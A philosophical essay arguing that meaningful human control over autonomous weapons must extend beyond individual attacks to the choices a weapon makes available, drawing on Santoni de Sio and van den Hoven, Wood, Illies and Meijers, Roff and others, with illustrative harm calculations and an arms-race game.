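Some people think it wrong in principle to leave life and death to a machine, however advanced. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute this position to the Holy See, among others, and critics often put it in terms of human dignity. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) likewise argue against autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules on the conduct of hostilities better than humans do. On views like these, a munition that recognised surrender perfectly would still be objectionable. The tracking and tracing conditions don't rule out autonomous weapons in principle, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open the possibility that future weapons will meet both, but that would not satisfy these critics.

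### The thermostat and the law

Wood thinks the demand for tracking is too strong, because we control many things that track no reasons. For example, his office thermostat keeps the room at the 72°F he sets. If a colleague who may fall ill in a cold room is coming to a meeting, Wood has a moral reason to raise the temperature, but the thermostat does not respond to that reason.

In case this device seems too simple, Wood imagines one that learns to sense how warm he feels. On the day of the visit he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room and the colleague suffers. He also supposes he can change the setting only early in the morning. Wood says that the thermostat is still under his control, and that he is at fault if he forgot about the colleague.

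One reply is that we should test Wood and his thermostat together, because, as Kozlovski explains, the "system" that has to track reasons includes the people and institutions around the device. Together they do respond to the colleague's illness if Wood can turn the dial. The restriction to early mornings is meant to rule this out, but it works only because Wood could have remembered in time. Suppose instead that the colleague calls at noon to say he is on his way. Wood hasn't forgotten anything, but it is too late to turn the dial. It would be natural to say that the temperature is out of his control until the next morning, even though the thermostat is still following his instructions.

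The example therefore shows that people can control a device that tracks no reasons, provided they can respond to reasons on its behalf. Once the munition is launched, the commander is in the position of the man at noon. A gunner whose shell is in the air is in the same position, but the shell lands within a minute or so. The munition may search for an hour, and many more reasons to call off the attack can arise in that time. So the objection from tracking gets stronger as the time between launch and attack increases, and it hardly matters when that time is very short.

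Wood also considers someone who fires blindly into the air. The shooter does not control where the bullets land, but he clearly controls the gun, and he is using it criminally. Wood says that if we denied this, we would also have to say that wind undermines control, and that control requires "sunny skies and fair weather". The threshold of reliability answers the objection about wind. The reckless shooter is similar to a commander discussed by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the law and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They say that her case satisfies both tracking and tracing, because the weapon responds to her reasons, bad as they are. So they already accept that people can control a weapon and use it wrongly.

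Wood objects that international law does not require weapons to track reasons, or to change their behaviour in response to new moral information. He is right that the law places duties on people, but some of these duties continue during an attack. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. Since a munition cannot breach this rule, the duty falls on the commander, who cannot act on it once she has launched a weapon that she can neither watch nor recall.

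Wood could answer that a commander who cannot see breaches no duty, because nothing becomes apparent to her. But it is not obvious that the law lets her escape the duty by choosing to be unable to see. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest a better approach with their example of a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot ought to check beforehand, or have others check, that the system will let him do what he may be obliged to do. If he neglects this and the system then prevents him from doing it, responsibility for the collision traces back to the earlier failure to check. Before she launches, the commander should likewise ask whether the weapon will let her do what she may be obliged to do. Sometimes the answer will be that it won't, but that nothing requiring her to act is likely to happen in the time, which is close to what Wood would say.

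Existing law does not require tracking, but that is no objection to requiring it in a new instrument. Wood himself points out that the CCW experts' 2025 draft, since replaced, called for a weapon's effects to be "traceable and explainable" to those responsible for its use. He thinks this wording follows the philosophical discussion of control.

### Whose reasons count

Suppose a second commander launches the same munition over the same ground, but she would be glad to see surrendering crews killed. When the munition attacks the men on the hull, it does what she wants. By the reasoning about the commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon, the strike satisfies tracking. Whether the same strike counts as controlled therefore depends on whether the commander is decent or cruel.

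This is less absurd than it sounds if the purpose is to assign blame, since the cruel commander is plainly at fault, but it is a poor basis for deciding which weapons an army may use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that the reasons must be human and relevant. These reasons may belong to designers, programmers, legislators or policy-makers as well as to the operator, and people can disagree about which reasons are relevant.

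Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) aims to resolve an ambiguity in the account. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), he argues that the relevant reasons are normative rather than motivating. A motivating reason is one a person takes herself to be acting on. A normative reason counts for or against an action whether or not she cares about it. Both commanders have a normative reason to spare the crew, so the munition fails to track that reason in both cases.

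Whether an operator has meaningful control no longer depends on what the operator happens to want, which is an advantage in a rule about weapons. The drawback is that the cruel commander now lacks meaningful control over an attack that went just as she wished. Perhaps people use "meaningful human control" for two purposes, to identify who is responsible and to keep force within moral limits, and each reading suits one of them.

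Veluwenkamp also noticed a difficulty with his own proposal: some normative reasons apply to everybody. If preventing needless deaths is a reason for everyone, then a munition that responds to it is responding to a reason that the engineer, the commander, the defence minister and the enemy all share, so its responsiveness would not show who controls it.

Baum and colleagues answer that people have many of their reasons because of their roles. They write about AI agents in general, and their main example is software that manages a research leader's correspondence. She has a reason to make time for her students because she is their supervisor, even in a week when she does not feel like it. Similarly, the commander has a duty to spare a surrendering crew because she is in charge of the attack. Baum and colleagues accept that this limits the account to cases where someone has such a role. Armies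 usually have people in such roles, but often there are several of them, and their roles give them different reasons.

Even one person's reasons may not settle what to do. Kozlovski argues that reasons, when weighed, sometimes fail to favour a single course of action, and that this causes trouble for both tracking and tracing. If a tank is parked near an occupied farmhouse, two conscientious commanders might weigh the military gain against the danger to the family and reasonably reach different decisions. A munition will handle every such case according to its settings. Setting it to respond to "the relevant reasons" does not help, because those reasons do not determine a choice. Whoever chose the settings has therefore made the decision, and should be someone who knows that they made it.

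### Near and distant reasons

Baum and colleagues also use Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between proximal and distal reasons. Proximal reasons are close to a particular action, such as a driver's reason to brake now. Distal reasons are more remote and general, such as her plan to get home safely, her values, or the norms of her profession. A self-driving car can respond perfectly to every reason to brake or merge and still fail to respond to the plan the journey was meant to serve.

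Small actions can also add up to something nobody would have approved. In the correspondence example, there is a good local reason for each meeting the software declines. But over a week, most of the refusals go to students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The supervisor would reject this pattern if she saw it, but she couldn't see it from any single refusal.

The munition can go wrong in both ways. If a ceasefire takes effect at 2:00 a.m. and the munition is due to search until 2:30, it may attack a real enemy tank at 2:10, in the right place and with all its sensors in agreement. And if the army flies 300 night missions over one valley, each with 0.01 expected wrongful attacks, it should expect to destroy three civilian vehicles, so a commander who judges the risk of her own mission acceptable has not yet judged the total risk of the campaign.

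Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge set out a "normative agenda" before the system acts. It would specify the system's purposes, the limits of its authority, the wider considerations that apply when the rules do not settle a case, and the conditions in which it must hand control back to a human. Afterwards, the same person would inspect what happened and revise the agenda. The proposal is close to Wood's view that control belongs in the rules people set in advance, though it comes from the tradition he criticises.

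Baum and colleagues intend their agenda to complement human intervention during the action, and the conditions for handing back control specify when someone should step in. But a munition without a radio link cannot hand control back to anyone. Its designers can at most make it hold fire when its readings are doubtful, but a tank with a surrendering crew would not produce doubtful readings. Inspection is also harder when the weapon destroys itself and much of the evidence.

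### How far the effects reach

Tracing requires someone to understand the effects a weapon's use may have in the world. Some later versions omit these effects. A restatement by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio that Kozlovski quotes requires only that a person understand the system's capabilities and appreciate their own responsibility for its behaviour. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, keep the reference to effects in the world. An expert on the munition's sensors who accepted responsibility would satisfy the shorter version, but the original also requires knowledge of what may happen where the soldiers use the munition.

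It is less clear whether the original requires more than that. When Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply it to a general, they borrow a list of considerations from Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal, and every item concerns a particular operation. The general must consider the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power, the civilians who may be present, whether the weapon can comply with the law in that setting, how much supervision the mission needs, whether her staff can switch the weapon off, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained.

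They do add, again following Saxon, that the military advantage of speed may influence how much human judgement people come to regard as acceptable. This different kind of effect could spread through an army over several years without any one attack causing it, and a general could answer every question on the list without noticing it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also want designers to consider broader social implications, but for the purpose of deciding where a system should operate.

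Another of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples suggests that tracing could reach further. A captain tells a man called Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, and says he will have them all shot if Jim refuses. They cite the philosopher Frances Kamm, who holds that responsibility leads back to the captain because he created the choice Jim faces. So they already accept that tracing can lead to someone who shaped another person's options without carrying out the act.

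A government that supplies its commanders with anti-tank munitions changes their options by making one kind of attack quick and safe for their own side, though unlike the captain it threatens nobody. Whether tracing covers this change depends on how we read "use". If the word means particular launches, a munition that stays in its crate has no effects for anyone to understand, even if having it makes waiting harder for the commander to justify.

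## The case that control must extend to the choices a weapon makes available

The neutrality thesis holds that tools are morally neutral means and that we can judge only what their users do. Many people would say, for example, that there is nothing to judge about a munition in its crate until someone launches it. If the thesis is true, control over a weapon's inputs and outputs may be enough, since it already governs what users do with the weapon.

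### "Guns don't kill, people kill"

Philosophers seldom defend the neutrality thesis explicitly, but Heyndels (2023) names Joseph Pitt as a clear exception. In an essay in Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014), Pitt grants that people rarely kill with their bare hands. But he argues that a gun does nothing by itself, so people do the killing.

Pitt's main argument is that nobody can find a value in an object. He defines a value as someone's endorsement of a state of affairs they prefer, which motivates them to act. He considers the story that Robert Moses, a New York parks commissioner, ordered overpasses too low for buses to keep people from the inner city away from Long Island's beaches. Historians dispute the story. Pitt says that even if it is true and Moses was prejudiced, the drawings contain only a number for the height of the overpass, alongside others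 such as the depth of the roadbed.

Pitt adds that if objects did contain values, each would contain too many to tell apart. One engineer on the anti-tank munition may have wanted to spare farmers, another to finish on time, and a manager to undercut a competitor. Pitt also suspects that people deny that technology is neutral to escape blame. If a car's brakes fail and it hits a child, a person is at fault, either the driver who neglected the brakes or someone who made or inspected them badly. This position is attractive for autonomous weapons because many critics fear that people will blame the machine.

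An essay from the IEET, an institute for the ethics of new technology, cites autonomous weapons as a counterexample to the neutrality thesis because they can kill people by themselves. Pitt could answer that the munition attacks whatever its engineers and users set it to attack, so the responsibility lies with them, as it does with the brakes. The essay's remark about guns is harder for him to answer: even if guns do not kill by themselves, their presence makes a certain kind of killing much more likely. The size of that effect has to be settled by evidence, but Pitt's argument does not rule it out, because an object that contains no values can still change what people do.

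Pitt even says that we should consider "the consequences of the consequences of our actions". A minister who buys munitions and asks whether commanders will then attack more often is doing that. Pitt may be right that munitions contain no values, but it doesn't follow that people control everything that matters once they control how each munition is used.

Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, defend a weaker version. They hold that artefacts are never moral agents and never responsible for their effects, but can affect how we should judge an act. Suppose a terrorist presses a button on a suitcase, intending to kill ten million people. They die if the suitcase contains an atomic bomb, but nothing happens if it is empty. His intention is the same in both cases, but Peterson and Spahn think anyone who gives consequences some weight must judge the two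 acts differently.

This concession implies that a weapon can affect how we judge an act even if nobody uses the weapon. Suppose the commander shells some tanks at the edge of a village because she has nothing more precise, and the risk to the villagers is only just proportionate. If she had a crate of anti-tank munitions in her depot, the same barrage might be wrong, because she could have used them and spared the villagers. Peterson and Spahn can accept this, since they would still be judging an act.

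### The person and the gun together

The French thinker Bruno Latour thought a gun does more than transmit the action of the person holding it. "You are different with a gun in your hand," he said, and he thought the gun was different too. The line appears in the publisher's description of *A Philosophy of Gun Violence* (2022), which presents guns as inherently non-neutral because they are predisposed to a particular use.

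Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, explains Latour's reasoning with an example from traffic. A police officer, a street sign and a speed bump can all make drivers slow down in a crowded neighbourhood. Latour concluded that societies enforce their moral rules through things as well as people. In his view, when a flashing light gets a driver to fasten his seat belt, the driver, the car, its engineers and the police produce the action as a network, and singling out one of them as the agent is a matter of emphasis.

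Peter-Paul Verbeek accepts much of this but does not treat people and things as equals. In his own essay for Kroes and Verbeek's collection, he argues that moral agency arises from the relations between people and things, and that things are not moral agents in themselves. His favourite example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The scan shows the fetus through measurements that indicate its health, so the fetus becomes a possible patient and its parents have a decision to make. Once scans are available, declining one is also a decision.

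In the same collection, the philosophers Illies and Meijers accept that technology has these effects, but they reject Verbeek's conclusion about agency. They argue that a moral agent must be able to understand the moral demands of a situation, reason about them and act for good reasons. A man and a pistol together have these abilities only because the man does, and after a murder we punish only the man. If we broadened the concept of agency to include pistols, we would lose a useful distinction and gain nothing. Brey takes a similar view and calls artefacts "moral factors", parts of an arrangement that have moral implications without being agents.

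Illies and Meijers seem to have the stronger argument, at least for weapons. If the commander and the munition together counted as the agent, she could try to share the blame with something nobody can punish. Verbeek does not intend this, since he wants designers and users to take on more responsibility. But if that is the aim, it is simpler to say directly what they are responsible for.

### Action schemes and second-order responsibility

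Illies and Meijers propose looking at the options people have as well as what they do. They use the term "action scheme" for everything a person or group could do in a particular situation, together with how attractive each action is. An option's attractiveness is how likely the agent is to choose it if nothing else enters into her deliberation. It influences her choice without determining it, though people acting from routine tend to do whatever is most attractive.

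Suppose a woman is late for work, and the council has put a speed bump on her street. She can still drive fast or slowly, but driving fast is now less attractive because it may damage her car. The bump would affect someone else's options differently. Illies and Meijers imagine a wife who hates her husband and accelerates towards the bump because it is a chance to ruin his precious car.

They distinguish three contexts that shape an action scheme. The physical context includes what the munition can reach and destroy. The social context includes the law, the commander's orders and what her superiors will say if she lets a tank column escape. The intentional context includes her beliefs, fears and wishes, such as how far she trusts the munition and how much she dreads losing an aircrew. Two commanders with identical equipment can therefore have different action schemes. For example, if one of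 them doesn't know the munition exists, launching it isn't among her options.

Illies and Meijers say that whoever introduces an artefact bears "second-order responsibility" for how it changes other people's action schemes. First-order responsibility is the ordinary responsibility people have for their own acts. If the commander launches the munition recklessly, she is fully responsible for the attack, even though the government gave her the munition. But the government is responsible for having made that kind of attack available and attractive. Its responsibility may be indirect and partial, because many other people also shape what commanders do.

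It can still be serious. Illies and Meijers think that Fagin, who trains boys to steal in *Oliver Twist*, is worse than his pupil Oliver. They also hold that nobody is to blame for another person's choices. Cases of force do not contradict this, because someone who is forced to act has not acted in the full sense, and whoever used the force is responsible for the act. A government that supplies munitions does not force its commanders to launch them, so the launches are still the commanders' own acts.

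Designers can change an action scheme in small ways. Tollon (2023), in *Reactive agency and technology*, describes how an object can request, demand, allow, encourage, discourage or refuse a particular use. A low wall discourages trespassers, while a high one with an electric fence refuses them. In 1996 the mayor of Cluj, in Romania, wanted to shorten the city's rakes because workers were leaning on them. Similarly, engineers could build a launcher that requires two officers to turn their keys. The commander could still choose to attack at once, but she would have to persuade a colleague. Tollon thinks our tendency to give in to such temptations also justifies asking whether some technologies should exist at all.

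Second-order responsibility goes further than the duties involved in tracking and tracing. Illies and Meijers contrast it with "meta-task responsibility", an idea Jeroen van den Hoven put forward in 1998, before he helped to formulate those two conditions. Meta-task responsibility is the obligation to ensure that someone can carry out a task without causing harm. A government with this obligation would give the commander training, good maps and perhaps a radio link to the munition. It would not have to ask whether she will now attack in cases where she used to wait.

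Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, also propose a second-order duty, a "duty of moral control", which responds to gaps between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it should have. This duty again concerns how well someone controls a system, whereas Illies and Meijers ask what people will be able and inclined to do because the system is there.

### Whether a set of options can be good or bad

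Peterson and Spahn think this approach rests on a mistake about what morality applies to. They were responding to an earlier version from 2009, in which Illies and Meijers suggested that it might be better, other things being equal, for people to have more options, and that one situation is morally better than another if it gives people a good option that the other lacks.

Peterson and Spahn object that only acts are right or wrong, or good or bad. On a standard consequentialist view, an act is right if its consequences are at least as good as those of the alternatives. The theory compares acts within a situation, and they say it makes no sense to use it to compare sets of alternatives. A set also does not automatically have the properties of its members. For example, all the books in a library may be green, but the set of those books has no colour.

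They also think that options nobody takes cannot make things better. Suppose engineers invent a source of abundant, clean energy, but we know for certain that no one will ever use it. Peterson and Spahn see no reason to call this an improvement. Likewise, they think the situation would have been no better if the Nazis had also possessed a less harmful gas but still used the one they did.

Illies and Meijers reply that moral theories have never been only about acts. Virtue ethicists judge people's characters, and some consequentialists judge motives by their consequences. In their example, the driver of a trolley with failing brakes has two options, both of which involve killing people. It seems natural to say that she would be in a morally better situation if she had a third option in which nobody died.

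It does seem natural, but perhaps only because we expect the driver to take the third option. If we were certain she would ignore it, Peterson and Spahn's verdict would look right. Illies and Meijers could account for this with the other half of their definition. An option that nobody will take is hardly attractive to anyone, so its presence need not make the situation much better. They would then have to give up the idea that adding a good option is enough to improve a situation, but they could still say that governments are responsible for the options they create.

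Peterson and Spahn also object that second-order responsibility is really first-order responsibility, because bringing about an action scheme is itself an act. This seems correct, but it does little to weaken the argument. Buying a thousand munitions is an act we can judge like any other, though to judge it properly we need to know what it will lead commanders and enemies to do. Peterson and Spahn would themselves assess new technologies by their actual, foreseen or intended effects. They also accept that giving people morally attractive options is praiseworthy, so long as we value those options as means. A minister who followed either account would therefore have to investigate much the same things before signing the contract.

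They also object that the approach is too broad, because storms and volcanic islands change a sailor's options just as a faster boat does. Illies and Meijers reply that responsibility arises only where an event is linked to intentional action. For example, people are responsible for designing a nuclear power station so that its operators have enough options during an earthquake, even though nobody is responsible for the earthquake itself.

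Selinger, Aguilar and Whyte (2011), in *Action Schemes*, found an internal inconsistency in the account and suggested how to avoid it. Illies and Meijers report two of their criticisms and reject both. The first is that attractiveness seems to be a feeling. Illies and Meijers reply that travelling by car is attractive partly because of what it costs and how long it takes, which are not feelings. The second is that action schemes would have to be real things, existing somewhere and able to motivate people. They reply that an action scheme is just a list of what someone could do. Her beliefs, desires and emotions motivate her, and learning about a new option can affect them.

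*How artefacts influence our actions* (Pols, 2013) offers a way to make this point without referring to schemes. On Pols's account, artefacts influence what we do because facts about them change our reasons for action. The commander has a reason to attack tonight because the munition puts none of her own people at risk. The account is also meant to help explain why artefacts sometimes fail to influence people as their designers expected. For example, if the commander has heard that the last munition destroyed a tractor, she may have a stronger reason not to use the next one.

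A crated munition is also not much like the energy source nobody will use, because it can give people reasons to act even if nobody ever launches it. The enemy may hide his tanks among farms, and the commander's superiors may press her to attack, simply because they know she could launch the munition. Peterson and Spahn have no reason to ignore these consequences.

### Safer missions, and more of them

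Illies and Meijers describe how energy-saving light bulbs made it cheap to leave the lights on, so many people left them on for longer. Limits on where and when a weapon can operate might have a similar effect. They can make each mission safer for civilians, and commanders may launch more missions as a result.

Total expected wrongful attacks = number of missions × expected wrongful attacks per mission

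In the earlier example of the anti-tank munition, which uses invented figures, the commander should expect 0.6 wrongful attacks per mission by day over 20 km² of farmland. At that rate, commanders might keep the munition for emergencies and fly only 10 missions in a campaign, for an expected total of 6 wrongful attacks. If the army then restricts it to small areas at night, the rate falls to 0.01 per mission, and officers who would never have risked using it before have little reason to hesitate.

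| Missions | Expected wrongful attacks per mission | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 300 | 0.01 | 3 |
| 600 | 0.01 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 |

With 1,000 missions, more civilians lose their vehicles, and probably their lives, than before the army took its precautions, but with 300 missions the number is half what it was before. The break-even point depends only on how much the risk per mission has fallen. Here it has fallen by a factor of 60, so the total rises only if the number of missions grows more than 60-fold, to over 600.

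This supports the view that control over inputs and outputs is enough. Sixty-fold growth is a lot, and if the army flew ten times as many missions, it would still do only a sixth of the harm it did before. So making weapons safer doesn't always backfire. But a smaller improvement would be offset by less growth in missions. If better precautions only halved the risk of each mission, total harm would rise once the number of missions more than doubled.

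The enemy's response can also shrink the margin. Suppose that after the first few hundred night missions the enemy starts parking tanks beside farm machinery, and the density of look-alike vehicles in the search areas rises from 0.02 to 0.05 per km². The expected number of wrongful attacks per mission is then 0.05 × 5 × 0.1 = 0.025. The break-even point falls from 60-fold to 24-fold growth, or 240 missions, and 1,000 missions at this rate would produce 25 wrongful attacks.

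Some of the extra missions will replace something worse. The calculation so far has assumed that they replace nothing, which biases it against the munition. Heather Roff makes this point in *Magnifying human confusion* (2024), an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. She thinks it illogical, and possibly inhumane, to prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate system just because a person fired the mortar.

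Suppose some of the 1,000 missions replace artillery barrages, each of which would have destroyed 0.05 civilian vehicles on average. If 80 do, the army avoids 4 wrongful attacks, which cancels the rise from 6 to 10. If 200 do, it avoids 10, and the total for both weapons falls from 16 to 10. So even a hundredfold increase in missions can reduce harm to civilians if about a fifth of the missions replace such barrages.

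A mission that replaces waiting, by contrast, adds its full 0.01 and avoids nothing. To know whether the munition has done more harm than good, we therefore need to know what the commander would have done without it. Even a perfect record of every search area, sensor match and explosion would not tell us that. The calculation also leaves out everything except civilian vehicles hit by mistake, including any harm the additional missions do by prolonging the fighting or killing soldiers in battles that nobody would otherwise have fought.

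### When a new option makes everyone worse off

The army in this calculation could at least decide to fly fewer missions. When two states each decide whether to acquire a weapon, both may choose sensibly and still end up worse off. Suppose their payoffs are as follows, with State A's first in each pair.

| | State B holds back | State B arms |
|---|---|---|
| State A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| State A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

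If B holds back, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by arming whatever B does, and the same is true of B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both arm and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if nobody had invented the weapon. Each state still has the option of holding back, but that no longer guarantees it 3, because the other state now has the option of arming.

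Each government has reason to buy the weapon even if it can see where this leads. If only A had the weapon, A's payoff would be 4 and B's would be 1. B would then gain by buying it too, which would raise B's payoff to 2 and lower A's to 2.

Suppose that both states control their munitions perfectly, so that no farmer ever dies. The payoffs might stay the same, because they could reflect the cost of the weapons, or the danger that each side will strike first in a crisis because it can do so quickly and without risking its own soldiers. Better control might even make arming more tempting, since governments would have less reason to fear a scandal. So even excellent control over inputs and outputs on both sides may not return the two states to a payoff of 3.

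Repetition might make it worthwhile for both states to hold back. Suppose they face the same choice every year, and each will arm permanently if the other ever does. If both always hold back, each gets 3 a year. A state that arms first gets 4 that year and 2 a year afterwards. Holding back is at least as good as arming if each government values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. But each must also be able to see whether the other has armed, which may be difficult if a permitted weapon and a forbidden one differ only in their software.

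This result depends on the payoffs. If mutual arming gave each state 3.5, perhaps because the munitions deterred invasions, the new option would benefit both. If arming alone gave a state only 2.5, neither would want to arm as long as it expected the other to hold back. The game therefore shows that having more options can make everyone worse off, which refutes any general principle that more choice is better, but it does not show that autonomous weapons make states worse off.

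In a 1973 article, the economist Thomas Schelling found the same structure in ice hockey. Players went without helmets because the others did, even though they knew the danger. A rule that took the choice away could leave them all better off. Schelling had argued earlier, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), that being unable to do something can be an advantage in bargaining. For instance, there is less point in threatening a cashier who cannot open the safe.

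In these cases an option does harm because of how other people respond to it. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin pointed out in his 1982 essay *Is More Choice Better than Less?* that a new option can be a burden in other ways. Deciding takes effort, and once people can choose something, others can hold them responsible for not choosing it. Parents who can test for a genetic condition before birth may face blame or pressure that earlier parents did not.

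The commander is in a similar position, since her superiors can now ask why she didn't launch. She might wish she had never received the munition, even if she thinks it is well designed and would use it carefully. But she would not be better off without it in every respect, and the villagers she would have shelled if she didn't have it would certainly not be better off.

### Control before, during and after war

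People who defend meaningful human control might reply that it already covers all this. In their 2016 paper, Roff and Moyes identified three nested levels of human control, which apply before, during and after war (*ante bellum*, *in bello* and *post bellum*). In her essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff describes human control broadly, as "the set of structures humans create to manage the conduct of war". A decision to buy or not to buy a weapon could certainly belong to that set.

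The army that flies 1,000 night missions is a test of the reply. Before the war, its engineers test the munition, its lawyers review it and its officers train with it. During the war, a competent commander plans each mission. Afterwards, investigators examine every destroyed tractor and hold people to account. Nothing seems to be missing at any of the three levels, but the total number of wrongful attacks rises from 6 to 10, and nobody was responsible for asking whether it would.

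Roff also uses two terms from American military doctrine. "Positive control" is the assurance that people will carry out authoritative instructions, and "negative control" is the prevention of unauthorised use. Headquarters authorised all 1,000 missions and the crews flew them as instructed, so headquarters had both kinds of control. Neither kind requires headquarters to consider how many missions it is authorising, or whether it would have authorised them had they been more dangerous for its own side.

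This is probably because Roff and Moyes started from the individual attack, as Moyes had when he coined the phrase. From that starting point, measures taken before a war matter because they make later attacks lawful and predictable. Roff describes meaningful human control over autonomous weapons as a way to provide "processes and rules for their permissible use". A government could have good rules for every use of a weapon without considering whether having the weapon makes it more willing to fight. Drones provide some evidence on that question.

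States could still add the missing question to the pre-war level by requiring a government, before it buys the munition, to estimate how many missions its commanders will fly, what those missions will replace and how its rivals will respond. This would fit Roff's broad description of control. It might even suit the history of the phrase "meaningful human control", since she reports that Moyes privately called it a "political concept" for bringing states to the negotiating table. The reply is a good account of what meaningful human control could include, but a less convincing account of what the requirement already demands.

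Even with this addition, a government's internal procedures could not solve the problem of the two arming states. However carefully State A reviews its own purchases, it still does better by arming if B is going to arm. Only some understanding between the two can get them back to 3 each.

One could object that this argument stretches the word "control" too far. If controlling a munition required controlling what rival governments buy, then no army has ever controlled its rifles. If every weapon fails a requirement, that requirement can't distinguish acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. Wood, whose claim is about control over the weapon itself, could say that the number of missions is a matter for strategy and foreign policy. That number may be very important and still have nothing to do with whether the commander controls the munition.

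He would be right about the commander. She cannot decide how many munitions her country buys, and it would be unreasonable to say that she lacks control over tonight's attack because a ministry failed to think ahead. Illies and Meijers do not ask this of her, since they hold people responsible for action schemes only to the extent that those people can shape them. But campaigners and states usually describe the aim of meaningful human control as keeping people in charge of the use of force, and that includes how often armies use it. Ministers, headquarters staff, designers and, where rivals are involved, several governments together can influence how often this happens, mostly when they decide whether to adopt a weapon, how many to buy and who may launch it. So the commander may have full control over each of her attacks even though her government never really decided that there should be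 a thousand of them.

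## Knowing how a weapon works and judging its effects on society

A defence minister deciding whether there should be a thousand missions might first ask the engineers for a report on the munition. A good report would cover how the software combines radar, engine noise and vibration, and its error rates on different kinds of ground. Even a perfect report would not settle whether her country should have the weapon. Someone who thinks control over inputs and outputs is enough could reply that the report gives her what she needs, because she can set sensible limits and leave the rest to her commanders.

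The report covers how the weapon works and how it behaves in use, but not its effects on society, meaning the changes its availability causes across many users and over time.

### What it takes to know each

Engineers learn how a weapon works by taking it apart, reading its code and, if the software learned from examples, running programs that estimate which features of an image or sound most influenced how the software classified it.

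They have to test separately how the weapon behaves in use, because that also depends on what it encounters. Suppose they want to show that the munition mistakes fewer than one in 600 farm vehicles for tanks, the rate that would make the daytime missions as safe as the night ones. If it makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. They therefore need about 1,800 tests without a mistake, in conditions like those in which soldiers will use the weapon. A hundred tests without a mistake would show only that the rate is probably below 3%.

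Even 1,800 error-free tests could be misleading if every tractor on the range had its engine idling and the munition later met one pulling a plough. The husky classifier went wrong in a similar way by relying on snow. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) argues that meaningful human control requires operators to know that a weapon is reliable and suits the setting, but she does not try to justify or condemn autonomous weapons on this basis.

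To judge the weapon's effects on society, the minister has to compare what would happen with it and without it, across everyone likely to use it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that her own army uses the munition carefully, an ally buys some and uses them over busier areas, and a militia captures a stock and launches them by day over farmland. The chance of misidentifying a farm vehicle is 0.1 for all three. The last column gives the number of wrongful attacks each would have carried out with older weapons.

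| User | Missions | Expected wrongful attacks per mission | Total with the munition | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own army | 300 | 0.01 | 3 | 5 |
| Ally | 200 | 0.05 | 10 | 8 |
| Militia | 50 | 0.6 | 30 | 10 |
| All three | 550 | | 43 | 23 |

If only the minister's own army has the munition, it spares two civilian vehicles. If the ally has it too, the total is 13 with or without it. Once the militia has it, there are 20 more wrongful attacks than without it. The engineers' report is the same in each case, and the minister cannot learn from it whether a militia will capture any of the munitions.

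Nobody will observe both totals for the same user, either, so the minister has to estimate the missing one, for instance by comparing countries that acquired a similar weapon with countries that did not. This is much less precise than testing a weapon on a range, because the countries will differ in many other ways.

### Why one does not follow from another

A competent armourer can explain every part of a rifle and say how accurately it shoots at 300 metres, but not who will obtain it or what they will do with it. It is also possible to know a weapon's effects without knowing how it works. Suppose a navy fits a dozen frigates with software that picks out incoming missiles on the radar, and nobody can explain how the software does it. If it has passed thousands of realistic tests, can fire only at fast objects heading for the ship, and is useless without a frigate's radar, the navy may know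 its effects quite well. By testing and limiting the software in this way, the navy has put it in what Robbins calls an envelope.

Designers may also not know a technology's effects because people can use it in ways nobody planned. Tollon notes that the rakes in Cluj were already good for leaning on, although nobody had designed them for it. He recommends looking at both a technology's separate effects and how it becomes part of people's lives. Self-driving cars, for example, may reduce accidents, but cities may also have to rethink how people travel and how to plan streets, which even a very accurate accident rate would not show.

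Technical knowledge is still useful evidence about societal effects. If the munition uses cheap commercial sensors and soldiers can learn to launch it in an afternoon, a militia is more likely to copy it than if it needs a specialist crew. Engineers can also change the effects, for example by adding a code that anyone who captures the munition would need to arm it. But the minister has to combine these facts with others about smugglers, allies and rivals, about which the engineers have no special knowledge.

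Technical knowledge can also be enough to reject a weapon. If tests showed that the munition would hit more civilian vehicles than tanks everywhere the army might plausibly use it, the minister could refuse it without considering allies or militias. Good test results would not be enough to approve it, because they remove only one of the possible reasons for refusing.

### What explanations contribute

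Many people want AI systems to be explainable, so that a person can find out why a system reached a particular result. Explanations help mainly with predicting and correcting the system's behaviour. If an explanation shows that the munition relied on engine noise, engineers know to test it on tractors under heavy load. After an accident, investigators can ask whether the same cause will produce more accidents. An analyst using a decision-support system may notice that a recommendation rests on an outdated photograph.

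However, an explanation of one result does not show how often the software goes wrong, and the programs that produce explanations can be inaccurate. Publishing how the munition recognises tanks would also help the enemy to disguise them. Finally, an explanation of why the munition attacked a particular vehicle cannot show whether the army would have attacked at all without the munition.

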